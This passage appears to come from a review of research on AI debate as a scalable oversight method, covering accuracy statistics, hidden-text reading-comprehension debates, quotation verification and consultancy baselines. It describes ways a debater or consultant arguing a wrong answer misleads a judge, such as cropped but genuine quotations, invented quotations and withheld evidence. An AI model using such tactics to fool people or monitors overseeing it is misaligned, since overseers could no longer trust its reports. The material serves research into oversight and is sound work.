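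The gap recovered also becomes unstable when f and b are close together. If a judge scores 85 percent blind and the upper reference is 90 percent, each one-point change in accuracy after the debate changes the gap recovered by 20 points. On such questions, the plain difference in accuracy is easier to interpret.

### How uncertain a percentage is

Any accuracy score would come out a little differently with another sample of questions. Count each correct answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If the judge's true accuracy is p, an answer lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, or variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent answers add up, so n answers have a total variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a proportion divides the variance by n², which leaves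 p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95 percent of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error is 4 points, so the 95 percent interval extends about 8 points either way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) used 100 school mathematics problems to compare a judge working alone with several protocols.

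In the formula, n is the number of questions, not the number of answers. Asking the same question in both orders, or ten times, averages out the judge's inconsistency but does not show how it would do on other questions. Kenton and colleagues therefore averaged the two orders for each question before calculating their intervals. Treating the judge's two answers to a question as independent could make the standard error look up to 30 percent smaller than it is.

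The human blind score is a more extreme case, because its 480 judgements cover only 24 questions. The standard error would be 2.2 points if the judgements were independent, and 10 points if every judge gave the same answer to a given question. The true figure is somewhere in between, so the 60 percent is much less certain than it would be with 480 independent judgements. Asking several questions about one story raises the same problem, since a model that misunderstands the plot may get them all wrong. Laitenberger and colleagues' 2,086 questions come from only 115 documents.

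### A replication with 40 questions

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran Khan and colleagues' published code on 40 questions per protocol, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, debater and consultant. The debaters used their first argument each time instead of the most persuasive of 16. The experiment took about four hours and cost around $60.

| Condition | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy | Standard error |
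|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 16 | 40% | 7.7 points |
| Consultant defends the wrong answer | 13 | 32.5% | 7.4 points |
| Consultant defends the right answer | 39 | 97.5% | 2.5 points |
| Debate | 33 | 82.5% | 6.0 points |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 30 | 75% | 6.8 points |
| Full text | 34 | 85% | 5.6 points |

Fleming had predicted that debate would raise the judge's accuracy by at least 20 points. Accuracy rose by 42.5 points, with a standard error of 9.8, so the evidence that debate helped is strong even with so few questions. The post mistakenly gives the average for consultancy as 57.5 percent. The counts of 13 and 39 add up to 52 out of 80, or 65 percent.

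The gap recovered is (33 − 16) / (34 − 16), or 94 percent, well above the 60 percent in the original study. But one more or one fewer correct answer after the debates changes this figure by almost 6 points. If the judge had got two fewer questions right after the debates and two more right with the text, the figure would have been 75 percent. With two more right after the debates and one fewer with the text, it would have been 112 percent.

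A standard approximation combines the errors of the three scores:

SE of g ≈ √(SE(a)² + g² × SE(f)² + (1 − g)² × SE(b)²) / (f − b).

For Fleming's results this gives 18 points and a 95 percent interval from 59 to 129 percent, so the replication cannot distinguish a debate that recovers three fifths of the gap from one that is as good as reading the story. This calculation assumes the three scores are independent. If all three conditions used the same 40 questions, the true error could be smaller, but calculating it would require the individual answers, and Fleming reports only totals.

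Khan and colleagues' headline figure of 62 percent has a similar weakness. It appears to come from the 47 questions they also gave to human judges, which would make its 95 percent interval roughly 30 to 94 percent. The result from their larger set of 400 questions, about 60 percent, is the better number to cite because, assuming similar accuracies, it would be uncertain by only about 11 points either way.

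Accuracy was lower when the judge could ask questions, and Fleming also suggests from this that questions help only when the debaters are more strongly optimised. But the difference was three answers out of 40, which could easily be due to chance.

### How many questions a five-point difference needs

Suppose a judge is 75 percent accurate under one protocol and 80 percent accurate under another. If researchers test each protocol on its own sample of n questions, the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √((0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20)/n), which equals √(0.3475/n).

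By the usual standard, an observed difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that size, chance would push the observed difference below the threshold about half the time. To be detected 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting 0.05 = 2.8 × √(0.3475/n) gives n ≈ 1,090 questions for each protocol. Near 50 percent accuracy, where scores vary most, the number rises to about 1,560.

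| Questions per protocol | Standard error at 80% accuracy | Difference detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (Fleming) | 6.3 points | about 26 points |
| 100 (*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*) | 4.0 points | about 17 points |
| 128 (Kenton and colleagues, per task) | 3.5 points | about 15 points |
| 400 (Khan and colleagues, larger set) | 2.0 points | about 8 points |
| 1,090 | 1.2 points | 5 points |

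Using the same questions for both protocols reduces the number needed, because hard questions lower both scores. Only questions that the judge gets right under one protocol and wrong under the other affect the comparison. If D is the share of such questions, d is the difference in accuracy and n is the number of questions, the standard error of d is √((D − d²)/n). Suppose the judge is right only under the second protocol on 10 percent of the questions and only under the first on 5 percent. Then D is 0.15, and about 460 questions are enough to detect the 5-point gain. If the verdicts under the two protocols were unrelated, D would be 0.35 and the number needed would go back to 1,090.

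This saving matters because good questions are scarce. The two large sets that Khan and colleagues filtered from QuALITY for their model judges contain 691 questions in total. Even with all 691, researchers could reliably detect a 5-point difference only if they ran both protocols on the same questions and exactly one of the two verdicts was correct on no more than about 22 percent of them.

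## Judging a debate about a text the judge cannot read

In the first debates about QuALITY stories, the debaters and judges were all human, and the arguments did not help the judges, who could still look at the story briefly. Later researchers hid the story from the judges completely, then replaced the human debaters with language models, and finally replaced the human judges too.

### Arguments that added nothing to quotations

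For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. Writers had up to 500 characters for each argument and attached one to three short passages from the story. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The two writers on a question worked independently, so neither replied to the other.

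The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds to consult the story and choose. They rotated through three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with both writers' passages, and the story with the passages and arguments. On the questions whose wrong answers had tempted both hurried and careful readers, judges were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with the passages, and 71.7 percent with the passages and arguments. The three versions ranked in the same order on the other questions. In a later survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some from the beginning and some after finding them too misleading.

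Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) suspected that judges needed to see each argument answered, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* they had ten writers add a counter-argument to each one. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer arguing for the right answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The writer of the counter-argument replied that the masters were probably bounty hunters, and quoted lines suggesting that the ship was a trap.

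This time the judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32, and they had up to five minutes for each judgement. With the story and the passages, they were right 74.8 percent of the time and wrong 17.5 percent, and they abstained on the rest. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2 percent of the time and wrong 20.7 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the researchers changed the payments so that abstaining was the best choice for judges who were less than 75 percent sure, the judges made fewer mistakes, but the arguments still didn't help.

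Both results are weaker evidence against debate than the papers' titles suggest. The judges in the comparison group already had the passages chosen by both sides and some time to search the story themselves. The experiments therefore measured how much arguments add to that evidence, not how much a debate helps a judge compared with nothing.

### Practised debaters and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues hid the story from their human judges, who saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Speeches were limited to 750 characters, including at most 250 characters of quotation. Consultants had double these limits, so that judges got the same amount of material per round in debate and consultancy. Without the story, judges usually started close to guessing. In 91 percent of the debates, the judge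 initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 percent.

Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates with human debaters and 74 percent of 96 consultancies with human consultants. The paper reports this difference as significant (p = 0.04), but a rough calculation from the counts gives a 95 percent interval from about zero to 20 points. The two groups were also not fully comparable, because the researchers added consultancy four months after the debates began.

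Consultancy looks worse by the judges' scores than by its 74 percent accuracy. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round they requested. A judge who stopped immediately and gave each answer 50 percent would score log₂(0.5) = −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. An average round of consultancy raised the logarithm by only about 0.01, less than the 0.05 penalty, so the consultancy judges would have scored better by stopping immediately.

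When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, the judge accepted that answer 40 percent of the time. In 52 percent of all mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence without being asked.

The result was different when GPT-4 argued, with human judges right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. Both figures are far above chance, so its arguments helped, but adding an opponent did not improve accuracy further. With only 87 debates and 76 consultancies, though, the experiment could easily have missed a 10-point advantage for debate.

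GPT-4 was also unconvincing as a consultant when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87 percent of the time in those cases, and only 74 percent when it defended the right answer. An opponent has little to expose if the judge can already tell that the consultant is wrong. GPT-4 was not much better as a debater, since 35 percent of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 percent for people. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that better prompts might have made the model argue more skillfully.

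### Language models as judges

Khan and colleagues put much more effort into the debaters. In their main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo was debater, consultant and judge, and for each turn they kept the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments. They also rewrote the prompts repeatedly to stop models assigned a wrong answer from conceding. As in the debate about Teena, software marked the genuine quotations.

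Each debate lasted three rounds, which the researchers considered the minimum for a real exchange because debaters could criticise their opponent in the second round and answer criticism in the third. Debaters could write up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300, so both kinds of transcript had at most 900 words of argument. These limits mattered because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The judge ruled on each transcript twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. For consultancy, the researchers ran every question once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with the consultant defending the wrong one, then averaged the results.

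The judge was right 76 percent of the time after debates and 54 percent after consultancies, compared with 48 percent blind and 92.5 percent with the full story. Debate therefore closed about 60 percent of the gap between judging blind and judging with the full story, and consultancy closed 13 percent. There were only 47 questions, so consultancy's six-point gain could be chance. On the larger set of 400 questions, judges again did better after debates than after consultancies or alone.

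The poor result for consultancy reflects the judge's weakness as much as the consultant's skill. Human judges in the same study were right after 78 percent of consultancies, so some judges can do better than guessing even when the consultant is skilled.

Khan and colleagues also gave the same transcripts to weaker judge models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo. Stronger judges were clearly more accurate after debates, but hardly more accurate after consultancies. Stronger judges also read the full story better, which widens the gap between their accuracy with and without it. Consultancy therefore recovered a smaller share of that gap as judges improved, while debate's advantage over consultancy grew.

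In a test with up to six rounds of debate, judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became markedly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. Every judge did worse when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters between rounds. In consultancy, by contrast, judges became more accurate as the rounds went on. The researchers suggest that asking more questions makes a model less inclined to go along with the consultant.

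### Three kinds of text and four judges

A result from science-fiction stories and mostly one judge model might not hold elsewhere, so Kenton and colleagues tried three tasks with a text hidden from the judge: QuALITY, BoolQ with its Wikipedia passages, and a version of GPQA in which debaters quote from an expert's explanation. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant over three rounds. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models (Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma7B).

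On the three tasks combined, both Gemini judges and GPT-3.5 were more accurate after debates than after consultancies or when answering blind. Khan and colleagues' finding thus carried over to other texts and to models from another company. Gemma7B, however, gained nothing from debates, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble with long ones. Both results suggest that a judge needs a certain level of skill before it can use arguments at all.

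But all four judges did best when they read the article themselves, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is better to give a judge the information directly than to pass it through debaters. If a developer can show the judge the whole text, these experiments give no reason to hold a debate instead. Debate is useful on such questions only when the judge can't read the source or would read it badly, for example because it is too long. The researchers would have taken accuracy close to the full-text level as strong evidence for debate, but the judges' accuracy with debate was not that high.

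They also compared three-round debates with one-round debates, and simultaneous turns with sequential ones. Neither choice made a significant difference. They suspect that on QuALITY the opening statements already contain what the judge needs. That would limit what we can learn from the hidden-text experiments about the 2018 proposal, which relies on debaters exposing flaws in each other's arguments. Debaters can't do this in a single simultaneous round, because neither has seen the other's argument.

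### Why assigned consultancy is an easy baseline to beat

In all these comparisons, the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Nobody defends the right answer in those cases, which lowers consultancy's score.

Suppose the judge's accuracy is r when the consultant defends the right answer and w when it defends the wrong one. If the consultant defends the right answer on a share q of the questions, the judge's overall accuracy is

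qr + (1 − q)w.

With assigned answers, q is 0.5. A judge that always believes the consultant has r = 1 and w = 0, so it scores 50 percent no matter how much the consultant knows.

In Fleming's replication, the judge's score after consultancy depends heavily on q, the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer. The judge was correct 97.5 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer (r) and 32.5 percent when it argued for the wrong one (w), which gives 65 percent when q is 0.5. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 answered 88 percent of the hidden-text questions correctly when it had the article. If Fleming's consultant had chosen its own answers and been right as often as Gemini, the judge would have scored 0.88 × 97.5 + 0.12 × 32.5, or about 90 percent. That is higher than the 82.5 percent it scored after debates, even though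 neither the judge nor the consultant would have been more skilled. The true figure would probably be lower, because the questions a consultant gets wrong tend to be hard for the judge too.

Kenton and colleagues found this reversal in practice. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate after open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it prefers, than after open debate. But a judge could have reached 88 percent accuracy by always agreeing with the consultant, and the judges were about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right.

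In open debate, judges rejected many more of the stronger model's wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. When 88 percent of the answers are right, each point of accuracy lost on the right answers cancels out a gain of about seven points on the wrong ones (0.88 / 0.12). A judge can therefore score higher on overall accuracy by trusting the model, even though a supervisor most needs to catch the wrong answers.

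Assigned consultancy is also handicapped because the judge reads only one side. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the judge also reads less text, because the single consultant had the same 150 words per turn as each of the two debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used fairer comparisons. In double consultancy, the judge reads the cases for both answers side by side, but the advocates don't reply to each other. In ensembled consultancy, the judge rules on each case separately and the researchers combine the rulings.

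| Protocol | Judge accuracy, easier questions | Judge accuracy, harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, debate led single consultancy by 9 points, but nearly all of that lead disappeared under double consultancy, where the judge reads both cases. On the harder questions, debate kept a lead of 3.7 points over double consultancy, perhaps because debaters can respond to each other. That explanation is uncertain, because judges in the same study were as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. Most of debate's apparent advantage over consultancy could therefore come from letting the judge hear both sides, which developers can do more simply with double consultancy.

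### Hidden-text debates since 2025

Few researchers have published hidden-text debates with model judges since 2024, so the best-known figure, about 60 percent of the gap recovered, is still for GPT-4-Turbo. In one exception, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) held debates on hard QuALITY questions between copies of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, in three sizes, before a judge that never saw the story. They compared debating instructions selected for winning with instructions selected for leading the judge to the right answer, so the study is more about how to prepare debaters than about how much a debate helps a judge. In one run with the smallest model, the instructions that won more debates also produced more accurate verdicts (a correlation of 0.89), but that run used only ten questions.

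Most recent work uses other set-ups. Carro and colleagues chose a capability gap, citing Kenton and colleagues' objection to hidden texts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate between models, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after a consultancy. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), vision-language models debated questions about images when their answers differed. Judges were again more accurate after debates than after consultancies, although both protocols worked badly for some pairs of models in which one was far more accurate than the other.

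Current judges still do worse when they cannot read the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested three model judges, without any debate, on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on supported claims and their accuracy on unsupported ones, was between 56.5 and 58.7 percent without the document and between 77.5 and 79.5 percent with it. In a related test, a frontier model without the source did worse than a mid-range model that could read it. A more capable judge cannot work out what the document said from an answer alone, so researchers could still use hidden texts to test how much of the missing information a debate conveys to today's models.

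## How quotations from the text change the verdict

A judge who cannot read the story still sees parts of it, because the debaters quote from it. In the trials run by Khan and colleagues, 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding.

Researchers can vary how much of the evidence the judge sees. A judge who sees only the arguments has to trust the debaters about everything that happens in the story. Usually the judge also sees checked quotations, which let it confirm at least that certain lines exist. Researchers can also show the judge only the quotations, or the full text. Comparing these versions shows how much of a debate's value comes from the arguments and how much from the text the judge sees.

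### How the quotation checker works

Khan and colleagues used a simple text search:

1. A debater, who has the story, puts each quotation between a pair of tags.
2. The software converts the quotation and the story to lower case and strips out the punctuation.
3. It searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken run of words.
4. If it finds a match, it labels the quotation as verified. Otherwise it labels it as unverified.
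5. The judge reads the labelled transcript, with an instruction to trust only verified quotations.

The check doesn't cover words that a debater puts in ordinary quotation marks without the tags, so the judge should treat those as unverified too. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. The debaters also see the labels from the next round on, and they are instructed to point out when an opponent offers no direct quotations. Kenton and colleagues used the same kind of check on all three of their hidden-text tasks.

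The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an earlier version in which even a harmless copying error left a quotation unverified. That version did not limit how much a debater could quote. Quoting the whole story would have turned the debate into an ordinary reading test, but the amount of quotation stayed roughly constant during training. Khan and colleagues limit each transcript to 900 words, so a debater cannot quote all of a typical story in their set, which runs to about 5,000 words.

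### A genuine quotation can still mislead

An exact match shows that the words are in the story, but not who spoke them, whether the speaker meant them, or what came just before. In an invented story, Mara leaves a mining station at night, and the question is why. Answer A is that she feared the reactor would explode. Answer B is that she went to look for her brother. Mara tells a friend, "Tell them I was afraid of the reactor. Nobody must know I've gone to find him."

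Debater A quotes "I was afraid of the reactor." The software finds those words in the story and labels the quotation as verified. But debater A has left out the words "Tell them", which show that the line is a cover story, so it looks to the judge like a confession.

Debater B has the better evidence but copies it carelessly, as "Nobody must know I have gone to find him." After the software removes punctuation, the story has "ive" where the quotation has "i have", so the match fails and the software labels an honest quotation unverified. A judge who follows the instructions would probably choose A. Debater B can still win by quoting the whole line in the next round, if there is one and B notices the mistake.

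The checker also strips out punctuation, so a debater can turn a question into a statement. If a character asks "She stole the map?", the checker will accept the quotation "She stole the map." It doesn't check who is speaking either, which is how a genuine quotation misled the judge in the debate about Paul in Tangier.

### Judges that believed unverified quotations

The labels help only if the judge acts on them, and at first the model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments did not. The researchers tested this on 150 questions by editing finished transcripts, either removing the quotation tags or relabelling one debater's verified quotations as unverified. With their early prompts, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same whichever debater's quotations they changed, so a debater could have invented passages without the judge penalising it.

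The researchers then explained the labels more explicitly and added advice about them to the judge's reasoning steps. After that, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations lost their verified label and low when the right side's did, as expected if the judge discounts unverified evidence. The researchers still list a tendency to believe unverified quotations among the biases of model judges, so the test is worth repeating whenever the judge model or its prompt changes.

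A strict judge heavily penalizes an honest debater for miscopying a quotation. This mattered little with GPT-4-Turbo, which mostly quoted accurately, but weaker debaters invented more of their quotations. In the human trial, unverified quotations from the honest side contributed to none of the wrong verdicts after debates and to 3 percent of those after consultancies.

### Quotations without arguments

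Khan and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies with only arguments, with only quotations, and with both. They used the same models and selected arguments in the same way as in their main comparison.

In both protocols, the judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with arguments and quotations together. The researchers argue that a model defending the wrong answer can lie more easily when it doesn't have to quote the story. The judge did best with quotations alone, apparently because the right answer had better lines to quote and free commentary gave the wrong side a chance to explain them away. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find transcripts with arguments easier to read and because the format is closer to how people use language models.

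The result agrees with Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, in which human judges did slightly worse with passages and arguments than with passages alone. The word limit may be part of the reason. When a debater has 150 words per turn, every sentence of argument takes the place of a possible quotation, so a transcript without arguments may contain more of the story.

Arguments may still be useful. The comparison covers only one judge model and one kind of question, and the story often contains a line that nearly answers the question. When the answer depends on combining several hints, a judge may need someone to explain how they fit together.

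### When the right side chooses the wrong passage

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' final trial gave 953 verdicts, 161 of them wrong. For each wrong verdict, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, then recorded what had contributed to the error. An error could have several causes, so the percentages do not add up to 100.

| Contribution to the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
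|---|---|---|
| The side with the right answer chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| The right answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% |
| The right answer required large inferences or guesses | 14% | 4% |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | not applicable | 74% |

Honest debaters often failed to quote a line from the story that clearly supported the right answer or clearly disproved an opponent's claim. They also wasted turns by repeating quotations from earlier rounds. By comparison, the judge misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in 25 percent of the wrong debate verdicts.

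The 67 percent is based on roughly 60 wrong verdicts, and the researchers already knew the right answer when they looked for better quotations, which may have made those passages easier to spot. Still, the figure suggests that judges would make fewer mistakes if debaters searched the text better, even if the judges did not improve. Khan and colleagues suspect that poor quotation choice is also one reason extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate.

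In consultancy, the usual problem was that dishonest consultants withheld evidence. Judges asked for contrary evidence and often got none, but an honest consultant also provides none when no such evidence exists.

### How much of the source a judge needs

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a recent paper on work outside debate, measures what a model judge must see to detect an error. In one case, a user asked how much it usually costs to add a storey to a home. A model given three passages replied that they did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. Once it could read the passages, it caught the error, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply was fluent and cautious, and a judge could find the mistake only by comparing it with the source. A judge that reads debate arguments without quotations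 is in much the same position, because it has no source text to check them against.

When the researchers gave the judge a tool for finding contradictions within an answer, the share of errors the judge found fell from 65 to 30 percent, though it also raised fewer false alarms. Most of the errors contradicted the source but were consistent with the rest of the answer.

A judge can find almost as many errors with a small part of the source as with all of it. On 166 answers, the researchers showed the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which came to 11 percent of the source. The judge found 91 percent of the marked errors, compared with 93 percent when it had the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.4 to 3.7 per error-free answer, so the result missed the target the researchers had set in advance. They ran this test once, with one judge model.

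If the same proportion held for a 5,000-word story, the judge would need about 550 words, which would fit in one of Khan and colleagues' transcripts, so a debate could convey nearly all the evidence that matters. But the researchers in this study chose sentences for their closeness to the claim, whereas debaters choose sentences that favour their side.

Giving the judge the wrong source can be worse than giving it none. A source for a different question raised its false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while the right source lowered them to 7.5. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the right source did much less harm, lowering the share of errors the judge found by 2 to 5 points.

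Even accurate material can distract a judge. In one study, a judge checking news summaries wrongly flagged 31 percent of correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70 percent when it also had a correct summary written by a person. The researchers think it compared the two short texts because that was easier than searching the article, and so objected to anything the person's summary left out. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped. The study did not test debates, but a debate judge might make a similar mistake by favouring the answer whose wording most resembles a quotation.

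The researchers numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for every error it reported. This reduced false alarms from 3.4 to 2.9 per error-free answer, and the judge still found almost as many errors as before. Researchers could try the same rule in debates by requiring the judge to name the verified quotation that decided the verdict.

### Is debate mainly a search for evidence?

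These results support the sceptical view that debate helps in the hidden-text experiments mainly by showing judges the right passage. Judges do better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, and better with the whole article than after a debate. One round of debate works about as well as three. Looking back on earlier research, Elasky and Nakasako also see promise in debate when the judge cannot read the source. If the sceptical view is right, a good search tool might help as much, and the experiments reveal little about whether a judge can follow a dispute that no quotation settles.

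The consultancy results partly answer this objection. Consultants had the same quotation checker and total number of words as the debaters, yet they barely raised the model judge's accuracy above its blind score. The judge therefore needs quotations chosen by opposing sides, although double consultancy could also supply those.

The other half of the objection is that many real tasks have no equivalent of an exact quotation check. No stored passage can establish that a new proof is sound or that a plan will work. Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge could not tell.

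They reply that useful forms of debate should rest on evidence the judge can check, and that the kind of evidence will vary by field. Debaters might quote trusted sources, use simulators in mathematics or cite experimental data in physics. Bowman likewise expects debaters to support factual claims with evidence such as links to scientific papers or code that a person can run. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debaters had to tag their evidence and give the web address of its source, and were warned that misrepresenting evidence would count against them.

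These checks vary in strength. Running a program shows what it does on a particular input, which can directly refute a claim that the program is correct. A link to a scientific paper shows much less, because the paper can be wrong and both debaters may be able to cite genuine papers that disagree. A story, by contrast, is the final authority on its own events. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work when the evidence is a whole scientific literature instead of one short story. They also expect stronger models to know things from training that the models cannot easily cite and no particular tool can easily verify. A judge could test claims based on that knowledge only by following the reasoning for and against them.

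## Judging when nothing is hidden from the judge

When the judge has the same material as the debaters, it can work out an answer itself and may not need the debate, whereas a judge that cannot see the story has to rely on the debaters. Debate should therefore be compared with the judge's accuracy when it answers directly, which is often already high. Debate can beat consultancy and still leave the judge less accurate than if it had read no arguments.

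Up to 2024, debates in which nothing was hidden from the judge rarely beat direct answering. In 2026, some judges improved greatly in experiments that used harder problems, newer models and a critic that was free to agree.

### Debates on standard benchmarks

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried to use debate to improve GPT-4's answers to ordinary benchmark questions. Copies of GPT-4 argued for two answers, and another copy chose between them. On all ten benchmarks except TruthfulQA, the judge scored lower than a single model using the best of four prompting methods. Taking the best of four scores favours the baseline a little, but probably not enough to explain the judge's lower scores.

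Khan and colleagues also tried debaters stronger than the judge. Claude 2 judged debates between copies of GPT-4 and did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments and recommended repeating the experiment with the next generation of models.

Models' reluctance to argue for wrong answers, already a problem on MMLU, also affected the project described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. Language models argued for the right or the wrong output of a piece of code, and people with no programming experience judged which of the two it would produce. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Weak arguments for the wrong answer make the judge's job easier, so this reluctance cannot explain why debate did worse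 than direct answering on Khan and colleagues' benchmarks.

### Five text tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge on five text tasks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, school mathematics, logic puzzles, and GPQA without the expert's explanation. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. The judges were the same four models as in the hidden-text experiments.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
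|---|---|
| Gemma7B | less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | more accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma7B was probably too weak to learn much from the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate had a small benefit or none. Even the gain for GPT-3.5 could be due to chance. If debate made no difference to any judge, and the four comparisons were independent, at least one would produce a p-value as low as GPT-3.5's about 14 percent of the time.

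These results combine all five tasks. GPQA alone had 128 questions, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 15 points. On a separate set of college-level questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies with assigned answers. In the open versions, where Gemini Pro 1.5 chose its own side, it chose correctly on 84 percent of the text questions. The strongest judge was about equally accurate under open debate and open consultancy, and the weaker judges were less accurate under open debate.

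Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini Pro 1.5 had given the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge had made its own logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use this. The 2018 proposal depends on the judge recognising a sound refutation.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict usually either lowered its accuracy or made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that weak judges replaced the debaters' reasoning with worse reasoning of their own. They also suggest that developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to them, and some extra training might help.

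### A proposer and a critic

The first results from 2026 were also discouraging. Elasky and Nakasako had GPT-5-nano judge GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judge Qwen3-8B. Judges did worse after debate than after consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. Judges that saw the proposed answers without any arguments usually did at least as well as judges that read a debate. Faulty tests distorted the programming results, but arguments also added nothing on the 2019 ARC puzzles, which have no such tests.

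For the larger study published in May 2026, Elasky and colleagues chose harder problems and gave the debaters different roles:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, decides whether to agree or disagree, and gives its reasons.
3. The proposer and critic each make two speeches, writing at the same time in each round.
4. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the debate, then rules whether the solution is correct.

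The critic is allowed to agree with the proposer, because forcing it to object would fill many transcripts with bad objections to good solutions. For comparison, the researchers used open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic. They also tested two shorter versions, one in which the judge sees only the solution and one in which it also sees the critic's opening statement.

The solution-only version is the closest equivalent to direct answering here, because the judge has to check a solution instead of choosing between two answers. It is also the cheapest way for a developer to use a model as a judge, so running a debate is worthwhile only if it outperforms this version.

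### Why macro-F1 replaces accuracy

In these experiments, 60 to 74 percent of the stronger models' solutions were correct, so a judge could score well on accuracy by approving everything. Consultancy pushes judges toward approving solutions because they hear only the case for approval.

Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead, which combines a score for correct solutions with a score for wrong ones. For correct solutions, let h be the number the judge approves, and let e be the judge's total number of mistaken verdicts, whether approvals or rejections. The score is

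F1 = 2h / (2h + e).

For wrong solutions, the formula is the same, except that h is the number the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores. It ranges from 0 to 1, and wrong solutions count for half of it even if they are rare.

In one pairing with published error rates, Gemini 3 Flash judged 120 puzzle solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, of which 75 were right and 45 wrong.

| | Consultancy | Debate | Approving everything |
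|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions approved, of 75 | 74 | 75 | 75 |
| Wrong solutions rejected, of 45 | 23 | 35 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80.8% | 91.7% | 62.5% |
| F1 for correct solutions | 0.865 | 0.938 | 0.769 |
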